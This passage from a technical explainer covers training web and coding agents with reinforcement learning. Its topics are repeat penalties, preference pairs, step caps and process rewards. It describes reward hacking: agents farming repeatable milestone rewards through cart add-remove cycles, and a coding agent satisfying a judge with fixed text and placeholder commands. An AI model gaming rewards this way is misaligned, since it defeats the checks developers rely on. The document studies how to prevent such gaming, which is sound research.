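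In the CodeGym example from the previous section, the agent kept asking for an unvisited server and getting the same location. It later marked the server as visited. The training pair starts from the history before the repeat, with the repeated search as the worse action and marking the server as the better one. The program can find this pair without a success label, human judgement or milestone test. Of the 8,000 pairs in the main experiment, 82.6% came from failed attempts.

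The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from such pairs without running new attempts. Let x be the history, y⁺ the better action and y⁻ the repeated one. The loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed copy of the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, controls how strong the preference is. The loss falls when the better action gains probability relative to the repeated one. DPO compares two actions after the same history, whereas GRPO compares whole attempts or scores.

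The comparison makes sense only if the later action would also have worked at the earlier point. This holds for the server search, because repeating the search changed nothing. It doesn't always hold for the kettle. In the 11-cycle attempt, the first new action after all the repeats is filling in the checkout form, so the rule pairs it with each of the 21 flagged steps. In 11 of those pairs, the cart is empty when the repeat happens, so the model would learn to fill in the checkout form at that point instead of putting the kettle back in the cart.

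A web-agent developer should therefore check that the better action is possible in the earlier state. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues deliberately mismatched the pairs by replacing each better action with one from an unrelated pair. Loops occurred in 36.1% of tasks, compared with 5.7% with the proper pairs.

Contrasting the better actions with the repeated ones also matters. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the better actions, 37.7% of tasks still contained a loop, and success fell to 21.3%.

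### What reduced loops in CodeGym

Chen and colleagues tested penalties and preference pairs on the same model, Qwen3-8B, with 300 held-out CodeGym tasks. The agent could take up to 30 turns, and the program summarised older steps when the history exceeded 4,096 tokens. The loop rate is the share of tasks with at least one repeated call that returned the same result.

| Training | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task |
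|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| GRPO, one loop-based reward per episode | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| GRPO, penalty at each repeat | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Preference pairs from CodeGym | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Pairs from CodeGym and other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |
| Pairs from other environments only | 55.3% | 31.3% | 15.1 |

With GRPO, penalising each repeat worked far better than giving one reward for the whole episode, which supports placing the penalty at the repeated step when the training method allows it. Preference pairs reduced loops further, but it is less certain that they are better than a penalty, because the researchers tuned β on separate tasks and averaged three evaluations of the preference-trained agent, while the GRPO result comes from one evaluation.

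The success rates in the first four rows are too close to tell apart, because random variation of two or three percentage points is normal with 300 tasks and a success rate near 25%. The clear benefit for this model is efficiency, since the preference-trained agent used about a third as many steps and half as many tokens.

The GRPO penalty also reduced looping when the researchers changed how much history the agent could see. With the full history, the loop rate fell from 29.0% to 13.7%. When the program cut off old history without summarising it, the loop rate fell from 65.3% to 24.7%, and success rose from 18.0% to 25.7%. The penalty may help most when the agent spends many of its steps in loops.

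Larger models gained more from preference training. In each row below, the researchers used pairs from the model's own attempts.

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Success, before and after | Steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
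| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

The 14B and 32B models each gained about seven percentage points, recovering most of the success they had lost when the program began summarising their history. Each result has some sampling error, but three models improved by at least five points, which is fairly good evidence of a real effect. The two models that gained least also shortened their attempts most, to about five steps. They may have replaced loops with early answers, while the others used more of the time they saved.

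The results outside CodeGym were mixed. Chen and colleagues took the model trained on pairs from several environments and tested it in four other settings. These included AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing code, and Open-AgentRL, which runs ALFWorld tasks through different software.

| Environment | Loop rate, before and after | Success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
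| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

Looping decreased in every environment, but the agent succeeded less often in AppWorld and ScienceWorld, the two environments that had supplied no training pairs. The untrained model rarely succeeded in either, so the declines are small in absolute terms. They are still a reason to be cautious about using a loop-reduction method on tasks the agent can barely do.

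The closest test to everyday web work was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions. Training on mixed pairs cut the model's loop rate on these questions from 22.4% to 1.2%. Its accuracy matched the untrained model's, although the same training had raised its success rate in CodeGym.

### Why fewer loops need not mean more success

Before training, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of attempts with a loop and 68% of those without one. If loops caused the whole difference, eliminating them would raise success to about 32%. Preference training eliminated most loops, but success rose only to 25.9%. More likely, hard tasks cause both loops and failures, so the task often remains hard after the loop is removed.

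An experiment without training supports this. Chen and colleagues blocked any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. Only 5.7% of tasks then contained a loop among the calls that ran, but the success rate was 25.3%, almost the same as before.

The blocker also did not reduce how often the agent proposed repeated calls. The agent proposed an earlier call again in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it, and it used slightly more tokens with the blocker because it still had to write every refused call. Training reduced these proposals to 13.6% of tasks. A blocker can limit the damage from repeated purchases or messages, but the agent still uses turns proposing them. The blocker can also refuse a useful check, since it blocks a repeated call before anyone knows what the call would return.

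Success can also rise with little reduction in looping. The agent trained only on pairs from other environments looped in 55.3% of CodeGym tasks, hardly less than the untrained agent, but it had the highest success rate in the table, 31.3%. It seems to have learned something useful about acting in general from those pairs. When Chen and colleagues combined them with the CodeGym pairs, the agent kept most of the gain in success and looped much less.

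An agent that stops repeating itself still has to choose a better next action. The researchers placed the preference-trained agent at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped. It repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the untrained agent, but took the recorded way out in only 19.2%, compared with 20.8%. The main change was that it ended the task in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. The GRPO agent showed nearly the same shift, as described earlier, so normalisation can't be the only cause.

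The training logs show a possible reason. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the repeated action from −40.6 to −132.6. It also lowered that of the better action, though by much less, from −44.0 to −51.1. The loss depends on the gap between the two, so the model can reduce it by avoiding the repeat without learning the recovery. The probability removed from the repeat can go to any other action, including giving a final answer.

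Stronger training can reduce loops while making the agent less successful. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but success fell to 19.3% and the average attempt lasted only 1.6 steps, which left the agent few chances to repeat itself.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical version of this point. Suppose the agent's summary leaves out so much that every working action it takes has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. If it makes an average of ε repeats per task after its history is first summarised, then

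average number of working actions after that point ≤ ε / δ

With δ at 0.1, an agent that makes 0.2 repeats per task can take at most two working actions on average. To take more working actions without repeating more, it must get better at recognising what it has already done.

The preference-trained agent looped less often, even among attempts of similar length. The share of attempts with a loop fell from 33.2% to 13.1% for those of 6 to 10 steps, and from 69.1% to 29.2% for those of 11 to 20 steps. The attempts compared may come from different tasks, because the trained agent finished many tasks sooner.

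Stopping early often saved time without reducing success. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of its attempts at these tasks, taking an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent had the same success rate but took 13.0 steps. The uncertainty is about six percentage points either way, so stopping early could have modestly lowered or raised the success rate.

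## Capping the length of an episode

A step cap ends an episode after a fixed number of actions, whatever the agent is doing. Unlike a repeat penalty, it doesn't require the training program to recognise repeated states.

### What a cap does to farming

The kettle example has a cap of 30 steps. The next table shows how lower caps change the returns when the agent earns 0.1 every time it reaches a milestone.

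| Cap | Direct route | Farm until the limit | Farm, then order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | not possible |

Any cap below 28 makes farming until the limit worse than the direct route. Farming and then ordering is harder to prevent, because two spare steps are enough for a cycle that adds reward. A cap of 8 leaves no spare steps, but then one failed page load makes the purchase impossible. A cap is therefore a poor substitute for one-time credit.

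The cap is more useful for supporting the other rules. With a cap of 20 steps, an episode can contain at most 19 repeats, so the designer can raise the penalty per repeat from 0.02 to 0.03 and still score every successful purchase above every failure. The cap also reduces the chance that a judge wrongly passes a milestone. If the judge has a 2% error rate at each step, that chance is 33% over 20 steps, compared with 45% over 30.

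A cap also saves computing time. Bai and colleagues needed 30 minutes on 128 processors and 24 high-end GPUs to collect 1,800 attempts at web tasks, averaging 13.2 steps each. They argue that a cap is better than giving less weight to long attempts afterwards, because the agent never takes the extra steps.

Finally, a cap favours short successes. If the agent sometimes buys the kettle in 12 steps and sometimes in 25, training with a cap of 20 can reinforce only the 12-step purchases. The cap does not favour shorter successes over longer ones when both fit within it.

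### Setting the cap

The best starting point for a cap is the length of successful attempts at each level of difficulty. A developer can run the current agent with a generous cap, keep the successes, and choose a cap that would have allowed about 95% of them to finish, plus a few steps for slow pages and errors. Repeated steps shouldn't count towards these lengths, or loops in successful attempts will raise the cap. The developer should measure the lengths again as the agent improves. If many successes finish just under the cap, the cap is probably cutting off other attempts that would have succeeded.

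The average length of an attempt is a poor guide to where to set the cap, because a few attempts are much longer than the rest. In WebGym, attempts that ended with an answer took an average of 7.8 steps on easy tasks, 9.9 on medium and 11.9 on hard, while the most common lengths were about 4, 5 and 6 steps. The caps that worked best were 10, 20 and 30 steps, or roughly 1.3, 2 and 2.5 times the averages.

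A designer can also limit each type of action separately. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a model that collects passages from a long document and can add, drop or link them. No training example needs more than six passages, so the model can make at most seven additions, three removals and four links. These limits leave room for mistakes but keep the model from adding and dropping passages in a loop. The program ignores any action over the limit instead of ending the episode.

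The same idea applies to the cart. If the agent can add a kettle only twice and remove one only once, it can complete only one cycle, however many steps it has left. It could still farm reward from the results page and the product page, so those would need limits too.

### Telling the agent how many steps remain

Whether the agent should see a countdown depends on whether the limit will exist in real use. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks with a real time limit from tasks where the limit is only a convenience for training.

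If the limit is real, they argue, the remaining time is part of the situation and the agent needs to know it. In one example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump to another state for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent can't learn this without knowing the time. In another example, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars can wait or attempt a risky overtaking move. An agent that knows the remaining time learns to adjust its risks to the time and distance left. Without that information, it settles on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking.

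A web agent with a real limit of 30 actions faces similar choices. With 20 actions left, it can still compare another kettle, but with three left it should go to the checkout or report what it has found.

If the limit exists only in training, an agent that sees a countdown can learn behavior that works only because the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward for a fixed time. When its input included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which gained some distance but would have left it on the ground had the episode continued. A web agent could similarly learn to guess as the countdown approaches zero.

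Hiding the countdown doesn't prevent farming. If the cap is fixed, an agent that can see its full history can count its own steps and leave the cart loop in time to order. Varying the cap makes this harder but also hinders legitimate planning.

*AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a budget-aware method for agents that inspect images, because the number of turns available in use is rarely fixed. For a web agent, the developer could vary the cap between episodes and state it in the prompt, so that the agent learns to work within whatever limit it receives.

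### Scoring an episode that runs out of steps

When the cap ends an episode, the training program can count the unfinished attempt as a failure, leave it out of the update, or add to its reward an estimate of what the agent would have earned later.

**Counting it as a failure** teaches the agent to finish in time. With an outcome reward, the attempt scores 0. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) goes further and gives −1 to an attempt that exceeds the turn limit without submitting an answer, to discourage endless searching. A wrong answer then scores higher than no answer. If two attempts in a group submit wrong answers for a reward of 0 and two run out of turns, the wrong answers get advantages of +1 and the unfinished attempts get −1, so training reinforces guessing.

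*Long-MDR* (2026), a report on training research agents, applies its penalty for reaching the cap only to unsuccessful attempts. An agent that needs every available step to find the right answer therefore loses no reward. Penalties can't lower a valid attempt's score below zero, so running out of steps never scores worse than a wrong answer that earned nothing.

Another option is to score the unfinished work. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that its coding agent reached its limit on turns or text in about 20% of attempts, often because it kept rechecking its solution or wrote tests too strict for its own code to pass. The program now submits the code when the limit is reached, but reduces the reward with a penalty coefficient of 0.5. A correct solution still earns some credit, but the agent earns more if it submits the solution itself. This works for code in a test environment, but a program shouldn't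 make a real purchase of whatever is in the cart at the limit.

**Leaving it out of the update**, or masking, avoids punishing an agent for an attempt that might have succeeded with more time. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to find clues in long videos, multiplies each advantage by a mask:

A′_i = M_i × A_i

M_i is 1 if attempt *i* finishes within the limits on turns and text, and 0 otherwise. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks attempts that run too long or give no answer, because including them made training unstable.

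Masking attempts that reach the length limit removes the penalty for getting stuck. Suppose an agent is asked to buy a kettle. Of four attempts, one buys it, one buys a toaster, and two click a greyed-out button until the limit. With a plain outcome reward, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Masking sets the advantage of the two stuck attempts to 0 but leaves the toaster attempt at −0.58, so training discourages buying the wrong item but not clicking the button repeatedly.

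Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, warn that discarding overlong attempts can make loops more frequent. Such attempts often came from an agent stuck in a loop, so discarding them removes the examples that would teach it to avoid looping. They give no figures for this effect, but the reasoning is sound.

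How a truncated attempt is treated should therefore depend on what caused the delay. *SWE-Master* masks attempts that failed because of errors in the test environment, which the agent could not have prevented. A web-agent developer could likewise mask attempts in which a site stopped responding. For other truncated attempts, the developer could count those with several repeats as failures and mask those that were still making progress.

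**Adding an estimate of later reward** suits tasks in which the limit exists only during training. The program adds the critic's prediction for the last state to the return. Pardo and colleagues call the method partial-episode bootstrapping. For a single step with reward r and next state s′, the value that the critic learns to predict is

- r, if the task itself has ended
- r + γ × V(s′), if the task continues or the time limit has stopped it

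where V is the critic's own estimate.

One test used a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and another worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and an episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent that estimated the reward it could still earn after the cutoff learned to head for the more valuable goal, although it often needed more than three steps to get there. A hopping robot trained with the same kind of estimate, in episodes of a few hundred steps, learned to keep going for at least a million.

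The method needs an accurate critic, which GRPO doesn't have. It is also dangerous with milestones that give reward every time they are reached, because it removes the limit on how much reward the agent can get by farming them. If the kettle is in the cart and γ is 0.99, filling in the form and placing the order has a discounted return of 0.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.09, while removing and re-adding the kettle forever has a return of about 5. The agent would learn never to order, so one-time credit has to be in place before the method is used.

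### Shorter caps in WebGym

Bai and colleagues compared two sets of step limits for their web agent. Its success rate on unfamiliar websites peaked at 38.2% with limits of 15, 30 and 45 steps on easy, medium and hard tasks, and at 42.9% with limits of 10, 20 and 30. With the shorter limits, the agent also learned from fewer attempts.

The shorter caps helped at every level of difficulty, even on hard tasks. Bai and colleagues suggest that a longer cap lets the agent succeed after a long, unproductive search, and training then reinforces the search along with the success. Their method learns only from successes, so a shorter cap removes these attempts from the training data. Shorter caps might have a different effect on a method that also learns from failures.

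The paper doesn't state the cap used in testing, but some test attempts at medium and hard tasks seem to have run past 30 steps. The agent was therefore probably allowed more steps in testing than in training. The result supports training with short episodes, but it doesn't justify giving the finished agent fewer steps.

The gain of 4.7 percentage points is larger than one would expect from sampling 1,167 test tasks alone. However, the true gain could be noticeably smaller, because each figure is the highest point on a test curve and Bai and colleagues report an average over repeated runs for only one other setting. For comparison, leaving repeated steps out of the update raised the peak from 33.0% to 34.5% in an experiment with a different mix of tasks.

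### When longer episodes help

Golubev and colleagues trained a software agent that seems to have benefited from longer episodes. When its progress began to level off in the first stage of training, they doubled the maximum number of turns and the amount of text the model could read. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. The agent also took more steps on average and submitted more of its solutions.

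Other changes weaken this evidence for longer episodes. The second stage also used harder problems, larger batches and different update limits, and the final agent could read twice as much text during the test. On two newer sets of problems, its success rate went from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, both well within the margin of error.

The two projects don't necessarily conflict. WebGym's agent answered hard tasks in about 12 steps on average, so a cap of 30 left plenty of room. Fixing a bug in a large program can take many more steps. A developer can look at the attempts that reach the cap. If most contain loops, a lower cap will save time and lose little, but if the agent was still finding new information in most of them, the cap is too low.

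This also suggests starting with short episodes and lengthening them when progress slows. Early in training, the agent is more likely to waste extra steps, and short episodes let the program collect more attempts with the same compute. *Evidence-State Rewards* limits the difficulty of the tasks instead of the number of steps, using only shorter documents and questions that need at most three passages for the first 20% of training.

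Raising the cap can lead an agent to take unnecessary steps again. *BranPO* (2026) trains a search agent in two stages and raises the limit to eight interactions in the second. Leaving redundant steps out of the update was important in that stage because it kept the number of searches from growing unnecessarily.

The cap can be higher in real use than in training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows its coding agent 60 turns in training and 150 in testing. Short episodes save a lot of computing in training because the agent has to attempt every task several times. In testing it needs only one attempt, and the extra turns give it time to read, check its work and submit it. *QUEST* (2026) reports that a research agent trained on at most 100 turns could continue for more than 200. Its software divides long attempts into shorter sessions, so the model never has to read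 the whole history at once.

### Charging for every step

A small penalty per step gives the agent a reason to finish before the cap. The program doesn't have to recognise repeats, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by changing the quantity in each cycle. But the penalty is the same for a useful check as for a pointless click.

If the cart milestone is rewarded every time, each two-step cycle earns 0.1, so the penalty per step must exceed 0.05 to make the cycle's net reward negative. With one-time credit, a penalty of 0.01 per step is enough to separate the two successful routes. The direct purchase returns 1.32, and the purchase after 11 cycles returns 1.10.

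Even this small penalty can make quitting the better choice. Suppose the agent gets 1.0 for ordering the kettle and nothing for milestones, and it either succeeds in 8 steps or fails after 30. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, a success returns 0.92, a failure returns −0.30, and giving up after one step returns −0.01. The agent does better by quitting whenever its chance of success is below about 24%, as a new agent's is on many tasks.

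Golubev and colleagues charge nothing until the attempt reaches a threshold. After that, the penalty grows in a straight line:

penalty = (steps taken − threshold) / (maximum steps − threshold)

An attempt that uses every allowed step receives a penalty of 1. With a threshold of 15 and a cap of 30, the kettle agent could compare products and retry a failed page without a penalty. If the agent earned credit every time it reached a milestone, the number of cart cycles that maximizes its reward would fall from 11 to 4.

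The penalty is too large, though, because a correct solution submitted on the last allowed turn scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an immediate failure. A maximum penalty of 0.3 would keep late successes well above failures.

### Ending the episode when a loop appears

The program can also end an episode before the cap, as soon as it finds a loop. The OpenHands rule stops an agent after four identical action-result pairs in a row. It would stop the agent stuck on the product page at step 9 instead of step 30, but it would miss the cart loop.

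A rule that counts every repeat in the episode would catch both. If the program stops the episode at the fifth repeat, the cart loop ends at step 12. An agent that farms milestones and still places an order can fit in only two cycles, for a return of 1.6 if it earns credit each time it reaches a milestone. That is much less than 2.5 but still more than the direct route earns.

Stopping at the first repeat would be too strict because many attempts that repeat a step still succeed. Chen and colleagues compared attempts with and without a loop for six models with compressed histories. On average, 59.5% of the attempts with a loop failed, so about 40% succeeded despite repeating at least one step. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 52%. The best threshold depends on the model, and a developer can estimate it by checking how often attempts recover after one, two or five repeats.

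When the program ends an episode for looping, it should score the episode as a failure. Masking the episode instead would remove the clearest examples of looping from training. If every step carries a penalty and the agent has no command for giving up, it can also loop to end a hopeless episode early and avoid further penalties. Penalizing the unused steps as well removes that advantage.

A gentler response is to let the agent start again. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains a search agent that sometimes keeps rewording a failing query. When the text written since the last restart grows too long, the program abandons that line of search and returns the agent to the original question. A count of repeats could also trigger a restart. On a website, clearing the agent's history doesn't undo its actions, so the program would also have to restore the site. Otherwise, the agent could start again with an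 item from the previous attempt still in its cart.

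## Protecting useful retries, revisits and checks

Repeat penalties, per-step penalties and step caps all discourage useful repetition as well as wasteful repetition. An agent may have good reason to reload a page after a network error or reopen its cart to check the quantity. Some of these repeats are verification actions, which check an earlier result without advancing the task. They earn no milestone credit, so the agent benefits from them only if they make it more likely to finish the task correctly.

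### Six repeats worth keeping

The table lists common repeats that help an agent, the signatures that wrongly flag them, and an exemption for each. A "write" is an action that changes the site or the files, such as editing an address.

| Useful repeat | Wrongly flagged by | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after a timeout | Same call; same call and result, if the retry also fails | Up to two retries after a temporary error |
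| Polling a running job | Same call; same call and result, until the status changes | A limited number of checks per job |
| Returning to a results list | Same address; same call and result, from the second return | The next step opens something new |
| Rereading a page after changing it | Same address; same call; same call and result, if the site didn't save the change | A write since the last reading |
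| Rerunning tests after an edit | Same call; same call and result, if the same tests fail | A write since the last run |
| Confirming that an order went through | Same call and result, if the shop hasn't listed the order yet | One free check per write |

Retries should go unpenalized only after errors that may go away by themselves, such as a timeout or a "server busy" message. After a "page not found" error, the same call will almost certainly fail again. The program should also reset its count of unpenalized retries only when the call succeeds. If every error allowed two more, an agent could retry a broken page until the step cap without a penalty.

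Polling is harder to protect. An agent that has asked a site to export a report may see "still running" four times before the file is ready. Exempting checks whose result has changed protects only the last one, and the agent can't know in advance which check that will be. A good solution is to give the agent a wait tool that returns when the job finishes or after a set time, so that a long wait takes one action. Without such a tool, the program can allow several checks per job and require some time between them.

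A rule meant to stop loops can easily penalise an agent that is waiting for a job to finish. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang and colleagues penalise command-line agents for commands that only wait, such as a 30-second pause, and for running the same command again within one stage of the work if the agent has changed nothing in between. An agent that pauses and then checks the job's status a second time breaks both rules, even though the job may have finished in the meantime without any action by the agent.

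Returning to a results list fits none of the usual exemptions from the repeated-state penalty. An agent comparing kettles opens one product page, goes back to the list, opens another and goes back again. The list hasn't changed, there was no error, and the agent has written nothing. The return is useful because of what the agent does next, so the program can wait one step before applying the penalty. If the agent then opens a product it hasn't seen, the program doesn't penalize the return.

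A check can be worth making even if it returns the same result as before. Suppose the agent corrects the delivery address and reopens the order summary. If the site saved the correction, the summary looks different and the exact-match rule doesn't flag the step. If the site failed to save it, the summary looks the same, and the rule penalises the agent for a check that found a real problem. Rereading a page after a write should therefore be exempt whether or not the page has changed.

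Software tests have the same problem, because an edit that doesn't fix the bug can leave the test output unchanged. Wang and colleagues' rule handles this case correctly, since it allows another run after any edit. But it doesn't let an agent rerun a test without an edit to find out whether the failure is intermittent. Allowing one rerun per failed test without penalty would fix this.

In the kettle example, placing the order ends the episode, so the agent can never learn to confirm the order by looking at its order history. A developer who wants this habit has to let the episode continue until the agent declares that it has finished. The first look at the order history is usually not a repeat, so the free check is still available for a second look if the shop is slow to list the order.

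### Closing the loopholes

An exemption changes the penalty formula only slightly. If e_t is 1 when an exemption applies to step t and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

r′_t = r_t − p × s_t × (1 − e_t)

where s_t marks a repeat and p is the size of the penalty, as before.

The write exemption must apply only to actions that read. In the cart loop, the agent always removes the kettle between two additions and adds it between two removals, so every repeated step follows a write. An exemption for all actions would therefore cover the 21 repeats that the exact-match rule flags in the 11-cycle attempt. Wang and colleagues' rule, as they describe it, has this gap. An agent that alternately created and deleted the same file would always have changed something since it last ran either command, so its repeats would be exempt.

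For a tool-use agent, the developer can label each function as reading or writing. A click on a web page could do either, so the program has to compare the site's database before and after the action.

An agent could also make pointless writes, such as switching a setting on and off, to get unpenalized checks. This matters little as long as checks earn no reward. But unpenalized checks shouldn't accumulate, or an agent that fills in a form with 20 fields could then check the same page 20 times without penalty.

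### Retries that may order twice

Some actions, such as loading a page, running a search or setting the quantity to one, are safe to repeat because doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Clicking "Place order", sending an email and increasing the quantity by one aren't safe to repeat. When one of these unsafe actions times out, the agent doesn't know whether the site carried it out before the connection failed.

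Suppose half of the timeouts on "Place order" happen after the shop has recorded the order. An agent that immediately clicks again ends up with two kettles half of the time, while one that first checks its order history, and clicks again only if the order is missing, ends up with one kettle nearly every time. The check raises the chance of success by about 50 percentage points. With an outcome reward of 1.0, that adds about 0.5 to the expected reward, so a penalty of 0.05 would not deter the agent from checking.

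That calculation holds only if the success test requires exactly one order. If the test requires only an order containing the kettle, both agents earn 1.0 and the check brings no benefit.

The repeat signature gives no protection here. The first click returned a timeout and the second returned a confirmation page, so an exact-match rule doesn't count the second click as a repeat. The developer should leave unsafe actions out of the retry exemption and instead let the agent make a check without penalty. Some services also let the caller attach a unique key to a request, which makes retrying safe because a second copy with the same key has no further effect.

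### A small penalty can remove a useful check

Most checks are worth much less than the one after a failed order. Suppose the agent has filled in the checkout form and can reopen the form to look for mistakes in the address before it orders. Without this check, 90% of its orders are correct, and with it 93%. The check is a repeat, because the agent has already seen the completed form. The agent has collected all 0.4 of its milestone credit in either case, so its average return is

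- without the check: 0.4 + 0.90 = 1.30
- with the check and a penalty of 0.05: 0.4 + 0.93 − 0.05 = 1.28
- with the check and a penalty of 0.02: 0.4 + 0.93 − 0.02 = 1.31

The break-even penalty here is 0.03, which is the gain in success rate from the check times the outcome reward. Training that maximises the average return therefore keeps the check at a penalty of 0.02 but removes it at 0.05, even though the check prevents nearly a third of the agent's mistakes.

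But GRPO, as described earlier, magnifies even a tiny penalty when every attempt in a group succeeds. If only one attempt in a group of eight includes the check, all eight succeed about 44% of the time (0.90^7 × 0.93). With a penalty of 0.02, the seven attempts without the check then return 1.40 and the one with it returns 1.38, which gives that one an advantage of −2.65.

The groups in which the check prevents a mistake don't offset this. Averaged over all outcomes, the careful attempt has an advantage of about −1.1 with a penalty of 0.02, compared with about +0.07 with no penalty. So with ordinary GRPO, a penalty that is small enough by simple arithmetic still trains the agent to stop checking. Setting a minimum of 0.5 for the standard deviation, as suggested earlier for groups in which every attempt fails, also solves this problem. The average advantage is then about +0.02 with a penalty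 of 0.02 and −0.04 with a penalty of 0.05, which agrees with the simple arithmetic.

This is a strong argument for exempting checks instead of relying on a small penalty. It is less clear how often trained agents lose useful checks in practice. The closest thing to a measurement is Chen and colleagues' finding that informative repeats became rarer after loop training. That finding doesn't show how many of the lost repeats would have changed the result, so the case for an exemption depends mainly on the arithmetic.

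### Retries early in training

The value of a retry depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Suppose the page with the delivery options times out after the agent has earned its last milestone. A retry works 80% of the time. If the agent then completes the order in 5% of cases, the retry is worth

0.80 × 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.04

A penalty of 0.05 for every repeated call makes the retry a net loss. Later in training, when the agent completes the order 90% of the time from that page, the same retry is worth 0.72 and the penalty hardly matters. The distortion is therefore worst early in training, but it can last, because an agent that has stopped retrying no longer gets the experience it needs to learn that retries have become more valuable.

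The problem is smaller if the program compares results as well as calls, because it then penalises only the 20% of retries that fail again. The expected penalty is 0.01, so the retry is worth making. If the page also led to another unearned milestone worth 0.1, the retry would be worth an additional 0.08.

A developer can also wait to introduce the penalty until the agent completes a reasonable share of its tasks. The drawback is that loops go unpenalised early in training, when the agent may loop most, so the step cap has to limit them.

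### Rewarding care creates another target

If a penalty discourages checking, a developer might reward the agent for checking instead. But the training program can only reward something it can detect, such as another test run or another look at a page, and an agent can do these things without being careful.

Wang and colleagues divided each attempt at a coding task into stages, such as reproducing the fault or verifying the repair. A stage earned +1 if it met its criteria and −1 if it didn't, and a language model judged some of the criteria. They anticipated the exploit mentioned earlier, empty test reruns, but don't report seeing that exact case.

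They did observe similar behavior. When they trained an agent without the rules against empty repetition, it learned to satisfy the judge by printing fixed text and by repeating placeholder commands or commands that only read files. Repeated commands that the rules would have caught rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level. With the rules, there were almost none.

The untrained model solved 44.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. After 30 training steps, the agent without the rules solved 49.4%, and the agent with them solved 56.0%. The agent without the rules therefore seems to have improved somewhat even while exploiting the stage rewards, but the rules made a substantial difference. The paper gives a single figure for each version, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

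The guard is strict, which makes its errors expensive. Let α be +1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, and β the reward for the stage. A step's reward before the guard applies is

α + 0.5β in a successful attempt
α + 0.2β in a failed attempt

If the step breaks a rule, its reward drops to −1 unless it was already lower. In a successful attempt, a flagged step in a successful stage falls from 1.5 to −1. In a failed attempt, it falls only from −0.8 to −1 if the stage succeeded, and stays at −1.2 if the stage failed. Each step has its own advantage, so the penalty falls mainly on the flagged step. Training therefore strongly discourages a useful status check if it is flagged in a successful attempt. Wang and colleagues use these rewards only in groups where no attempt succeeds or at least 75% do, and use the outcome alone in other groups.

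A study of video editing found a larger failure, in which the agent became so thorough that it often didn't finish. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers by choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cutting points, and finishing the sound and transitions. One language model scored every turn, and the finished edit received a separate score from fixed rules, a different language model, or both.

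The advantage of each turn was

A = A_outcome + λ × A_process

where A_process compares the turn's score with scores at the same point in other attempts at the task. The researchers trained one agent with λ fixed at 0.5. For another, they kept λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and used only the outcome for the remaining 20.

| Training | Overall score | Turns | Tool calls | Attempts cut off by a limit |
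|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, reduced to zero | 0.447 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent looked at 143.6 frames per attempt, against 84.2 for the agent trained on outcomes alone, and more of its turns contained a phrase that signals self-correction. But it often kept gathering evidence until it reached its limit on turns or text. It scored 0.482 at choosing shots, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and close to the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot on offer.

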